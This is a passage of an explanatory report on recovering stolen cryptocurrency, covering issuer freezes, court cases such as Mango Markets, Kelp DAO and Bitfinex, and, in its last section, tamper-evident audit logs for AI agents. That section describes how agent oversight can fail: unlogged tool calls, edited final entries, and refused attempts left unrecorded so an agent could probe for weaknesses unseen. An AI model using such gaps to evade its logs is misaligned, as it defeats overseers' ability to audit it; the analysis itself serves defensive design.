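The Act is less clear about what an issuer must do before an order arrives. Theft violates state law, so the Act, read broadly, might require issuers to block stolen tokens as soon as they learn of the theft. On a narrower reading, issuers only need to be able to block the tokens. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* gives June 9, 2026 as the deadline for comments and says the final rule would take effect 12 months after the Treasury issues it. On that timetable, the rule won't bind issuers before June 2027.

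### Wrongful freezes and safeguards

Anyone who can take tokens back from a thief can also take them from their lawful owner. By August 2026 Tether had released 1,303 of the 11,045 addresses it had frozen, or about 12%. The released addresses held roughly $750 million when Tether froze them. According to Bitquery, the median time from freeze to release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. BlockSec gives a median of 18.2 days, but it counts only addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025, which leaves out the longest waits.

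Bitquery describes the released addresses as false positives, partly because firms that label suspicious addresses had flagged only four of them. But those firms had also not flagged about 95% of the addresses that were still frozen. Some releases may have followed a reasonable investigation or a settlement. Even so, an innocent holder could lose the use of their money for over a year, and Bitquery found no published appeal process at Tether. Some customers told Weeks and Kharif that Tether charged a fee to return their tokens.

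Circle froze about a quarter as many addresses as Tether on Ethereum, but reversed 27.6% of its freezes, compared with Tether's 11.3%. This could mean that Circle makes more mistakes or is better at correcting them.

Freezes can also hurt people the issuer never targeted. Senders have paid $918 million in USDT into addresses that Tether had already frozen. Their wallets would have shown these payments as confirmed, but the recipients couldn't spend the money. Daodu (2026) warns in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that an innocent person who accepts stolen tokens in a private trade could have their address frozen.

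A mistaken forced transfer can be worse, because the council may already have paid the assets to someone else. Travers Smith warns that an innocent owner might then have claims against both the recipient and the council.

One sensible safeguard is to require more evidence for a permanent transfer than for a short freeze. Sui and Arbitrum stopped the money quickly and left its return to a later vote. A freeze could also expire after a few days unless a court extended it. This would limit the harm from mistakes, although courts would have to work faster than they often do. People replying to Arbitrum's announcement asked for published conditions for emergency action, rules on who may request it and a mandatory report afterwards.

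Requiring more signatures makes it harder for one person to abuse the power, but collecting them takes time. If the proposal is public while signers are still approving it, the thief may also see it.

### Reversible tokens and delayed transfers

In 2022 Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh, computer scientists at Stanford University, proposed tokens whose transfers could be reversed for a short time, such as a few days. A victim would submit evidence and put down a deposit. A panel of judges would vote first on whether to freeze the disputed tokens and then on whether to return them. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the freeze could follow them to other addresses.

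The main cost falls on people who accept these tokens. If a thief swaps stolen tokens for ether and the judges later return the tokens to the victim, the person who sold the ether is left with neither. Sellers would therefore want to wait until the reversal period ended, or charge more when paid in tokens that had moved recently. If courts or judges reversed one payment in 200 and sellers could never get their goods back, sellers would have to raise prices by about 0.5% to break even. Some buyers would also falsely report a theft after receiving their goods, as already happens with card payments.

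A delay before a transfer takes effect avoids much of this, because the recipient knows that the money hasn't arrived yet. For example, an exchange could delay large withdrawals from its wallets by 24 hours and keep a second key elsewhere to cancel them. A thief who stole the first key would face the same delay, so the exchange would have an extra 24 hours to detect the theft and respond. The exchange wouldn't have to give an issuer or council power over its money.

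Drift had no such delay on administrative changes, so the thieves could use their pre-signed approvals immediately, before anyone could notice that the withdrawal limits were gone.

A delay also makes honest users wait, and a trader who can't add collateral quickly may lose their position. The delay is useless if nobody is watching. Hacks in early 2026 took about 18 hours on average to become public, so a 24-hour delay would have been too short for some of them. Whoever holds the second key can also block lawful withdrawals.

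Automatic halts delay users only when they are triggered. Sypalo and Syrotin describe how monitoring software stopped trading on THORChain, a service for swapping assets between blockchains, within minutes of a theft in 2026. The thief still took $10.7 million. A more sensitive trigger might have detected the theft sooner, but it would produce more false alarms, and each one would stop every honest user from trading.

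## From an address to a person, and from a person to a judgment

If nobody freezes the stolen assets or reverses the theft in time, the victim has to find whoever controls the assets and persuade a court to act against that person. Even if someone does freeze the assets, a court may have to decide who owns them.

### Suing someone without a name

A victim who has traced stolen tokens usually has a list of addresses and no names. English courts allow claims against "persons unknown", whom the claimant describes by what they did, such as controlling a particular address. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer paid about 109 bitcoin to hackers who had locked a customer's computers, then traced 96 of the coins to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court held that bitcoin counts as property and ordered that the traced coins stay where they were.

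Claimants can get such an order quickly and without the other side present, but they normally have to promise compensation if the order turns out to be wrong.

To get a name, the claimant can ask a court for a disclosure order, which requires an exchange to hand over what it knows about a customer. In *LMN v Bitflyer* (2022), a hacked exchange traced some of the stolen coins to several other exchanges and obtained disclosure orders against the companies behind them. Many exchanges are abroad. Since October 2022, English procedural rules have expressly allowed claimants to serve these orders on foreign companies, but a foreign exchange may still ignore one. The customer file may also name someone who sold or rented out their account, or whose identity documents the thief had stolen.

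A court will also want the unknown defendants to be notified of the case. In June 2022 a New York court let the exchange LCX notify thieves by sending their address a token with a link to the court papers. A few weeks later the English High Court allowed the same method, alongside email, for Fabrizio D'Aloia, a victim of an online investment fraud. Binance's lawyers did much the same with its worldwide freezing order, sending tiny amounts of bitcoin to about 23,500 addresses (Lyon, 2026, *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*).

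A public ledger suits this kind of service because anyone can verify that the token arrived, though not that a person read the message. Even so, an exchange that later receives coins from one of those addresses will find it harder to claim it didn't know about the order.

### Proving that the tokens arrived

D'Aloia had lost about £2.5 million in USDT and USDC to a fake trading website. His expert traced some of the tokens through a series of addresses to an account at Bitkub, a Thai exchange, and D'Aloia sued Bitkub. In September 2024, after a trial, the High Court accepted that USDT is property and that a victim can trace it through a mixed balance, but it rejected the claim because D'Aloia had not proved that any of his tokens reached Bitkub.

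The main problem was how the expert had handled addresses where D'Aloia's tokens mixed with other people's. He said he had used the first-in, first-out rule, but he had not applied it consistently.

The choice of tracing rule can determine which exchange is found to have received the stolen tokens. An expert who switches rules between addresses can therefore steer the finding towards the exchange the client is suing, perhaps without meaning to. Both sides can read the same ledger, but a court still needs a method that someone else could repeat and get the same answer.

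Long trails make the claimant's job harder. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If an investigator is 90% sure of each link in a trail, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all the links are right is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for six links, and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 for seven.

So a trail that depends on seven fairly good guesses would fail the test. Links based on a simple transfer, with no mixing, are close to certain, so they don't weaken the trail in this way.

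A government can also lose part of its claim in court. In June 2025 the US Justice Department asked a court to give the government permanent ownership of $7.74 million in cryptocurrency that it linked to North Koreans working abroad. US authorities had already seized or frozen the funds in 2022 and 2023. Financial News (2026) reports that the judge granted this forfeiture for only some of them. He refused it for all but one of the cryptocurrency addresses because he did not consider them reasonably identified, although the evidence had been enough for a freeze.

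Tracing evidence often goes unchallenged because thieves rarely appear in court. In England, a victim called Jones obtained a freezing injunction and then a judgment over a cryptocurrency fraud. Kyrrex, an exchange, knew about the injunction by mid-September 2022 but did not apply to set the judgment aside until November 2024. Its expert had spent about half a year preparing a report. According to Reed Smith's *More lessons for crypto exchanges*, the court refused the application, partly because of the delay and partly because it found that Kyrrex was not directly affected. An exchange that doubts a trace needs to contest it early, even though a proper expert report takes months.

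Even a flawless trace to someone's account may leave doubt about who was using it. In September 2026 prosecutors told a Manhattan jury that a cybersecurity consultant had stolen around $53 million by exploiting bugs in Uranium Finance, a decentralised exchange. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that the defence said the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". To prove who was using an account, prosecutors usually need evidence from outside the ledger, such as seized devices, messages or exchange accounts.

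### Known people who may have broken no law

On October 11, 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana. He controlled two accounts there and used one to sell the other a large bet on MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges until its price had risen more than tenfold. This made the bet worth so much on paper that Mango's software let him use it as collateral to borrow most of what its users had deposited.

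No one had to trace him, because he announced his involvement on Twitter a few days later and described what he had done as "legal open market actions". He returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango, which ran automatically, had no rule against what he did and did not make borrowers promise to repay. He threw out the two market manipulation convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and he found too little connection to New York to hold the trial there. That part of the ruling doesn't mean that such manipulation is legal.

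In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million in around 12 seconds from automated trading programs on Ethereum. The programs watched for other people's pending purchases, bought the same token first, and sold it after those purchases raised the price. The brothers placed purchases as bait and ran validators, which sometimes let them propose a block. Prosecutors said the brothers used a flaw in widely used block-building software to see the programs' trades early and rearrange them, which left the programs holding tokens they couldn't sell.

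Prosecutors called this fraud, while the defence argued that the brothers had used predatory traders' own tactics against them. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. Prosecutors then asked for a second trial.

In both cases, anyone could reconstruct the trades from the ledger, and the argument was about whether the defendants were allowed to make them. That depends on what they had promised and what the other side was entitled to expect, and a list of transfers shows neither. Travers Smith points out that some decentralised services, including Drift and Aave, now publish terms of use that specify which country's law applies. If Mango had required users to accept terms that banned price manipulation, prosecutors would have had a stronger fraud case.

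Victims may still have a civil claim when a prosecution fails, because the standard of proof is lower and some civil claims don't require dishonesty. Mango's users got more than half of the money back through negotiation, long before any court ruled on Eisenberg's conduct.

### Known people whom no court can reach

US prosecutors say that Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematics prodigy, took about $65 million from two decentralised services through trades that distorted their internal prices. The first, Indexed Finance, lost about $16 million in October 2021, when he was 18. Its developers identified him within days by connecting the online accounts he had used.

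An Ontario court ordered Medjedovic to transfer the tokens to a neutral custodian. When he did not appear, it issued a warrant for his arrest in December 2021. Although he had already been identified, the US indictment alleges that almost two years later he took about $49 million from a second service, KyberSwap, and then demanded control of the service in exchange for returning some of the money.

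The indictment also alleges that after a bridge froze some of the proceeds, Medjedovic agreed to pay about $80,000 to an undercover agent posing as a software developer who could release roughly $500,000. Investigators therefore had his name, his addresses and a way to talk to him, but he was still at large when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in February 2025. If he ever stands trial, he may argue, as Eisenberg did, that he only did what the software allowed.

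The US charged one of North Korea's hackers by name in 2018 and two more in 2021, but it has even less chance of arresting them.

Some claimants who could not reach the thief have instead sued people who control the software. According to Travers Smith, which acted in the case, the company Tulip Trading sought a ruling that Bitcoin's developers owed duties to owners whose coins were stolen or inaccessible. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in London held that there was a serious issue to be tried, and that the answer would depend on how much control the developers had. The case ended without a trial on that question.

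North Korea never appears in US civil court, so its victims can win damages by default. Collecting the money is much harder. Gerstein, Harrow and Tolchin's *Letter-Motion to Consolidate 25-mc-527 with other related actions*, filed in February 2026 on behalf of twenty sets of claimants, puts the unpaid judgments against North Korea, Iran and others at over $2 billion.

The lawyers had started looking for cryptocurrency, and wanted Circle to hand over at least $2.5 million in USDC that they attributed to North Korea. They were also preparing to claim some of the roughly 530 million USDT in frozen addresses with "exposure" to known North Korean wallets. Exposure can mean nothing more than that money has passed between two addresses, so the lawyers accepted that the central question would be how much of the USDT belonged to North Korea. Thieves robbed Kelp DAO less than two months later.

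### The fight over the Kelp ether

The Kelp thief had borrowed about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lending services. The Security Council had seized 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, and only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders, collectively known as Arbitrum DAO, could release it.

On April 25, 2026, Aave Labs, Kelp and three other organisations proposed releasing the ether to help compensate victims. Voting began on April 30. The next evening, lawyers for three sets of people with judgments against North Korea served Arbitrum DAO with a restraining notice. The notice forbade the DAO to move the ether, and disobeying it would be contempt of court. One of the lawyers also posted the notice on the DAO's public forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*).

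The notice gives the amount of each judgment, before interest:

| Claimants | What North Korea did | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (2015) | Abducted and murdered a pastor | $30 million | $300 million | $330 million |
| Kaplan (2016) | Supported Hezbollah, which fired rockets at civilians in Israel | $38 million | $131 million | $169 million |
| Calderon-Cardona (2010) | Supported gunmen who killed Puerto Rican pilgrims at an airport in Israel | $78 million | $300 million | $378 million |
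| All three | | $146 million | $731 million | $877 million |

Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* summarizes the claimants' response and gives a total of $696 million, but the amounts in the notice add up to $877 million. The frozen ether would have paid about 8% of the $877 million, or just under half of the compensatory damages.

#### How attribution created the claim

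The claimants had no connection to Kelp, Aave or the theft. North Korea owed them money, so they needed property in which North Korea had an interest. The US government had long tied the Lazarus Group, a team of hackers, to North Korea. Once companies publicly blamed Lazarus for the Kelp theft, the claimants could argue that the ether had become North Korean property when Lazarus took it. Unchained reports that the claimants relied on an attribution by LayerZero, whose messaging system Kelp's bridge used.

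LayerZero was also among the organisations that proposed giving the ether to the theft's victims. By helping to name the thief, it had helped create a rival claim to the money it wanted to return. If the thief had stayed anonymous, or had been an ordinary criminal with no large unpaid judgments, the rival claimants would have had no argument.

US law normally protects a foreign state's property from seizure, but the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 lets victims of terrorism collect compensatory damages from a state sponsor's blocked assets. The parents of Otto Warmbier, an American student whom North Korea imprisoned, used the Act to claim money from a blocked account at JP Morgan. The assets have to belong to the state or one of its agencies, so the Kelp dispute depends heavily on whether a theft can give the thief's government any ownership of the stolen assets.

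#### Aave's answer

On May 4 Aave LLC, a US company that helps develop the Aave lending service, asked the court to cancel the notice. According to yyctrader in *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, the company argued that a thief does not become the owner of stolen property, so North Korea could not have owned the ether even if its hackers took it. Aave also argued that the claimants had no admissible evidence of who the thief was, only "internet-post hearsay opinions".

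The argument about ownership is probably the stronger of the two. A car thief can't sell valid title to the car, so it would be odd if the thief's creditors could claim it. But the Kelp thief borrowed the ether from Aave's software rather than simply taking it. In US law, someone who tricks an owner into handing over property can become its legal owner until the original owner cancels the deal. The claimants could try to argue that North Korea briefly had that kind of ownership. If they succeeded, the ether that the lenders lost to fraud would go toward North Korea's debts instead of back to the lenders.

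The argument about evidence is awkward for the cryptocurrency industry, which routinely attributes thefts to Lazarus. In *North Korea's 'Legendary' Lazarus Faces US Court Test Over $71 Million*, Kim Oi-hyun argues that people have treated the name as almost self-evident for years, and that a court is now testing it. Tracing firms may well be right about Lazarus, and an exchange can act on their opinion when deciding whether to block a deposit. A court deciding who owns $71 million also needs to know how they reached that opinion.

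In a filing quoted by DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void 'catastrophic' restraining order*, Aave also warned that "no one would dare to stop a thief" if the reward were a legal battle. This risk is real, because a council that leaves stolen ether alone has no restraining notices to answer, and a company that keeps its suspicions about North Korea to itself gives creditors no evidence. But the claimants are victims too. The Kims had been waiting 11 years for payment, and assets linked to North Korea seldom come within a US court's reach.

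If the court kept the notice in force, Aave wanted the claimants to put up at least $300 million to cover the damage from the delay. Under the New York rule behind the notice, creditors who restrain the wrong person's property are liable to the true owner for damage, but that liability is of limited use if the creditors can't pay.

#### Judge Garnett's order

Judge Margaret Garnett held a hearing on May 6 and issued an order two days later. She allowed Arbitrum's token holders to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and ruled that nobody who voted or helped with the transfer would violate the notice. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could receive it but not spend it.

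The protection for voters mattered because the claimants had told the court that DAOs are general partnerships, whose members can be personally liable for what the group does. Aave called the claimants' account of the earlier rulings "flatly false". Without the judge's assurance, a token holder might reasonably have worried that voting to release the ether would put them in contempt of court.

Garnett did not decide who owned the ether. As yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, she also left open the demand for a bond. The token holders approved the release in a preliminary vote that ended at about the same time, but Inabinet reports in *Arbitrum DAO Granted Liability Reprieve in North Korea Asset Forfeiture Case* that the rest of Arbitrum's process would take at least another 30 days.

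Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the amended proposal that followed the order, says that the ether would go towards restoring the backing of rsETH. In court, Aave had said that the ether belonged to users of its lending service. The two positions are partly compatible, because rsETH was the collateral for the thief's loans and restoring its backing would reduce the lenders' losses. But people who held rsETH without using Aave would also benefit, so victims of the theft may disagree about how to divide the ether even if the terrorism claimants lose.

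Another set of claimants had more success in July 2026, when a magistrate judge in New York let plaintiffs in litigation over the September 11 attacks pursue about $344 million in USDT allegedly owned by Iran's central bank (Mealey's, *MDL Plaintiffs Permitted To Enforce Iran Judgments With $344M Tether Assets*, 2026). The ruling offers the Kelp claimants limited help because it did not concern ether that hackers had just taken from identifiable victims.

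The Kelp dispute could affect far more than $71 million. The FBI has also blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, after which roughly $2.86 billion in assets was frozen or recovered. That is more than three times the total of all three judgments, before interest. If a court decides that North Korea gains a property interest in what its hackers steal, North Korea's creditors will have a strong reason to claim those assets as well.

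#### The relief fund and the suit against LayerZero

Aave, Kelp and others organised a relief fund, DeFi United, so victims of the Kelp theft did not have to rely entirely on the frozen ether. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* reports that by early May the fund had raised more than 137,700 ETH, worth nearly $327 million. Some of this still depended on votes and on the release of the frozen ether. If the total includes the frozen ether, the rest came to about $254 million, less than the $292 million in rsETH that the thief obtained.

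The Ethereum company Consensys and its founder, Joseph Lubin, contributed 30,000 ETH, and LayerZero gave 5,000, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. The blockchain project Mantle lent another 30,000 ETH.

The organisers also undid part of the theft's effect. On May 6 they liquidated the thief's positions on Aave and took the rsETH collateral. They planned to destroy the part of it on Arbitrum and cancel the matching bridge message so that nobody could use it to create more tokens. They also planned to borrow replacement funds so that Aave's users wouldn't have to wait for the court. The fund could do all this without identifying the thief.

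In May 2026 Kelp and LayerZero co-wrote the proposal to release the ether, and in September Kelp sued LayerZero. Kelp's bridge had relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages from other blockchains were genuine, so the thief needed only one false confirmation. Tracing the ether can't establish who chose that arrangement, who ran the verifier or what each company had told the other about the risks, and responsibility for the loss will probably depend on those facts.

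### What a permanent record made possible

The Bitfinex case is the best evidence that a complete record can lead to a very large recovery. After the 2016 theft, most of the stolen bitcoin stayed where the thief had put it. The thief sent the rest through thousands of transactions and an illegal online market called AlphaBay, which pooled its users' deposits much as a mixer does. Police shut down AlphaBay in 2017, and its internal records probably helped investigators match deposits with withdrawals, which they could not have done from the ledger alone.

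Investigators followed the trail to exchange accounts that they linked to Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan, in New York. With a search warrant, agents got into Lichtenstein's online storage and decrypted a file listing about 2,000 addresses and their secret keys. In early 2022 they used the keys to move about 94,600 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, into government custody. Lichtenstein later admitted carrying out the theft and received a five-year prison sentence for money laundering conspiracy. Morgan received 18 months.

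Investigators also know the addresses of the bitcoin stolen from Binance. In this case, though, Lichtenstein lived where US agents could arrest him and kept his keys where they could find them. But the record let investigators wait more than five years for those opportunities. A bank might have deleted its transaction data by then, and a witness might have forgotten the details. Lichtenstein couldn't remove the old transfers, so each new mistake or seized server could help investigators understand everything he had done since 2016.

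An even older theft ended similarly. In 2012 James Zhong took over 50,000 bitcoin from Silk Road, an illegal online market, by exploiting a flaw in its withdrawal system. Law enforcement agents found them in his house in Georgia in November 2021, some on a small computer hidden in a popcorn tin. The US government kept the coins because Silk Road was a criminal business.

In the Bitfinex case, it took longer to settle who should get the money. In January 2025 a US judge ordered the return of the seized bitcoin to the exchange. Bitfinex had already compensated its customers. In 2016 it cut every customer's balance by 36%, including those of customers whose coins the thief hadn't touched, and gave them tokens for the missing amount. By April 2017 it had redeemed all the tokens for a dollar each or exchanged them for shares in its parent company.

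Customers who took cash therefore recovered the 2016 dollar value of their loss but missed the later rise in bitcoin's price. Bitfinex has promised to spend at least 80% of what it recovers, after paying some smaller claims, on buying back and destroying LEO, a token it sold to investors in 2019. At the price on December 1, 2026, about $60,000 per bitcoin, the seized coins were worth around $5.7 billion. Much of the increase in value since the theft would go to people who bought LEO in 2019 or later.

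## What an AI agent's log records, and what it leaves out

Investigators could rely on the Bitcoin ledger years after the Bitfinex theft because the transfers had happened on the ledger itself. Once the network accepts an entry that moves one bitcoin from address A to address B, the bitcoin has moved. An AI agent's log, however, describes events in another system, such as a bank, an email server or a database. An entry might show a $50 refund when the bank actually rejected it or paid out $500. So a log can be false or incomplete even if nobody has altered it.

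An agent's log can also include the user's request, the company's rules and a manager's approval, which is evidence of a kind the ledger lacked in the Mango Markets case. So although an agent's log is usually weaker evidence of what happened than a ledger is, it can be much better evidence of whether anyone authorised it.

### What goes into a log

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads a request, looks up the invoice, asks a manager for approval and calls a payment tool. Logging software typically sits between the model and its tools and writes an entry at each step.

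*Agent Flight Recorder* describes an unusually detailed format. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked it against, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the documents and tool results the agent had used, the software versions involved, and who had delegated the task to whom. Because the proposed action and the command are recorded separately, a reader can tell when an error arose between them, as when the model proposed a payment of $400 but the command was for $4,000.

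The format leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some AI companies may forbid customers to log it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the task or prompt behind each action, so that an auditor can connect the action to something a person approved. A prompt shows what someone asked the agent to do, but it may not explain why the agent did something else. The model's written reasoning might help explain this, although it doesn't always match what drove the model's behaviour.

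Separate fields also make a log easier to search. To test the recorder, its developers planted failures in synthetic logs and then searched for them. A text search of ordinary logs for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The developers wrote both the failures and the searches, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real investigation.

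### A chain of three entries

Most proposals protect the log with a hash chain, the same device that links blocks on a blockchain. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

Here is a short log for the supplier payment. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
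|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice | – | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves a payment of $400 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Agent calls the payment tool: $400 to Acme | b94a | 20df |

Suppose someone changes the approval in entry 2 to $4,000. The hash of entry 2 changes, say to e503, and no longer matches the b94a stored in entry 3. They could replace b94a with e503, but that changes the hash of entry 3 too. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every later hash.

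Anyone who controls the whole log can do that in a moment. The chain is therefore much more useful if somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. An auditor who wrote down 20df before the edit will see that the log no longer ends with it.

| What goes wrong | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of 20df |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes entry 2 and leaves entry 3 as it was | Caught | Caught |
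| Someone edits entry 2 and recomputes the later hashes | Missed | Caught |
| Someone cuts off entry 3 | Missed | Caught |
| The agent makes a second payment through a tool that isn't connected to the log | Missed | Missed |
| The tool pays $4,000, but entry 3 records $400 from the start | Missed | Missed |

In the last two cases nobody tampered with anything, so there is no tampering to detect.

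*Agent Flight Recorder* includes a test of edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A chain alone caught nine and missed the one at the end. Someone who wants to hide what an agent has just done would start with that last entry, where a random error would almost never fall.

### Signatures and outside copies

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which an agent can also sign each entry with a secret key. Someone who edits the log without the key can recompute the hashes but not the signatures. Signing helps little if the key is stored on the same computer as the log, because an intruder may get both. Surapani and colleagues add that a signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that a person intended the action; the transfers out of Binance, for example, carried valid signatures.

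Outside copies can protect older entries even from an intruder who controls the agent's computer. The flight recorder collects events into batches of, say, 100. It hashes them, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, M, represents the whole batch. It then links each batch to the one before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁).

It publishes only the 32-byte Rₜ on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. The pairing structure, known as a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check one event without seeing the others. Zhang (2026) found in *Right to History* that a proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

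Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum. These estimates depend on network fees, which vary a lot. If the agent takes one action per second, an intruder could rewrite roughly the last 100 seconds of the log, plus anything the computer writes after the break-in. Batches of ten would shorten the 100 seconds to 10 and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

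Anchoring also makes it risky for an operator to show different versions of a log to different people. Each version can have a valid chain, and in the recorder's tests, checking the chain alone detected none of ten such forks. Comparing the logs with the published hashes detected all ten.

Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service or auditor can store the log's hash there instead of on a blockchain, and may find this simpler. Either way, the outside copy is only a hash. If the operator loses the log entries or refuses to hand them over, the hash proves little more than that a log once existed.

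### Actions that never reach the log

The flight recorder's designers say they don't guarantee that its log is complete. If an agent reaches a tool without going through the recorder, no entry appears, and the rest of the log looks normal.

Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their own computers, and built a program called PunkGo to keep one. However, PunkGo doesn't record refused actions. In one test, it logged an agent's 15 permitted actions but not its five attempts to write where it had no permission. An agent could therefore probe for weaknesses without its refused attempts appearing in the log. Zhang says PunkGo could be extended to record refusals.

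PunkGo also depends on what agents report. An agent runs a command outside PunkGo and submits the result. PunkGo checks the submission's format but not whether it is true. Zhang compares this to the public logs of website security certificates, which show who issued a certificate without checking that its contents are correct. Knowing who made a false statement, and when, can still help settle a dispute.

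A log is more complete if an agent can't act without creating a record, as on a blockchain. A company can get closer to this by keeping the passwords for its payment tools in a gateway that logs every call, and giving the agent no other access. The flight recorder's designers suggest running the gateway on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Even this setup wouldn't catch a tool that receives the right instruction but doesn't carry it out correctly.

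Records kept by the outside service can expose a false entry in the agent's log. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported. In the example above, the bank's entry for $4,000 would contradict the agent's entry for $400.

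Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes. It also works best when the agent is acting legitimately. A shared identifier would have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations much faster, but an agent breaking into a system may well not send one.

### The five requirements in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues set out what a log has to provide for each of the five parts of their audit verdict. They illustrate several of these with an agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't.

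| Requirement | The auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
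| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It shows which agent made a call but not which agent asked it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can an outsider trust the record? | The operator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A log can do well on one requirement and badly on another. Nian and colleagues therefore measure action recoverability in two ways: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, and the share of necessary details that survive for each one. Suppose an agent makes ten payments, and reconstructing a payment takes five details: the tool, recipient, amount, time and result. A log that contains all ten payments but only the time of each has

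coverage = 10/10 = 100%, fidelity = 1/5 = 20%.

Its operator could truthfully advertise that it logs every payment, although nobody could use the log to find out where the money went.

The integrity scale runs from 0 to 3: no protection (0), a log that only allows additions (1), a hash chain (2), and signatures (3). Even a signed log can lose its last entries unnoticed if no outside party has a copy, and the scale doesn't account for this.

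#### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Nian and colleagues also prove a proposition about rules that software can check, such as "a manager must approve every payment over $1,000". If even one field needed to check the rule is missing from every relevant log entry, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". The proof takes one step, because the check needs all of those fields.

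If the log format has no field for approvals, ten million entries will contain no more information about approvals than ten. Later analysis can't restore a detail that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere, so someone has to decide before the agent starts work which questions the log will be used to answer.

The proposition is a little too strict. If every payment was below $1,000, an auditor can tell without looking at approvals that nobody broke the rule. The proposition also stops applying once a log records the approval for even one payment in a hundred, although that log doesn't help anyone check the other 99.

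To seek redress, a victim needs to know which bank received the money, what the reference number is, and whether anyone can still stop the payment. A log may contain none of this, even if it records everything a compliance officer needs to check whether the agent followed company policy.

#### The evidence

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they developed themselves.

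A scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, reported 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the logs. The count may also be too high. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when the team ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, automated sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives.

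The results on speed are more convincing. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to go without a log.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about 12 of them held up. The sample of attacks is small enough that a filter that misses 6% of attacks would still block all 48 about one time in 20.

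The remaining experiment dealt with missing logs. The researchers slightly biased each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, much like a watermark. An auditor with the keys could then estimate which agent had written which part of a joint text. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the words and word fragments correctly.

When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's score for identifying the right agent fell to 21–24%, while other methods scored 0–4%. The measure seems to be stricter than simple accuracy, because the other methods scored well below the 17–25% expected from guessing at random among four to six agents. If it is simple accuracy, the method was close to useless in this test.

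"Recover" here means recovering evidence. The method might help show which agent wrote a fraudulent email, but it doesn't get any money back. Nian and colleagues also haven't yet audited a single working system all the way from violation to verdict.

### What the proposals say about remedies

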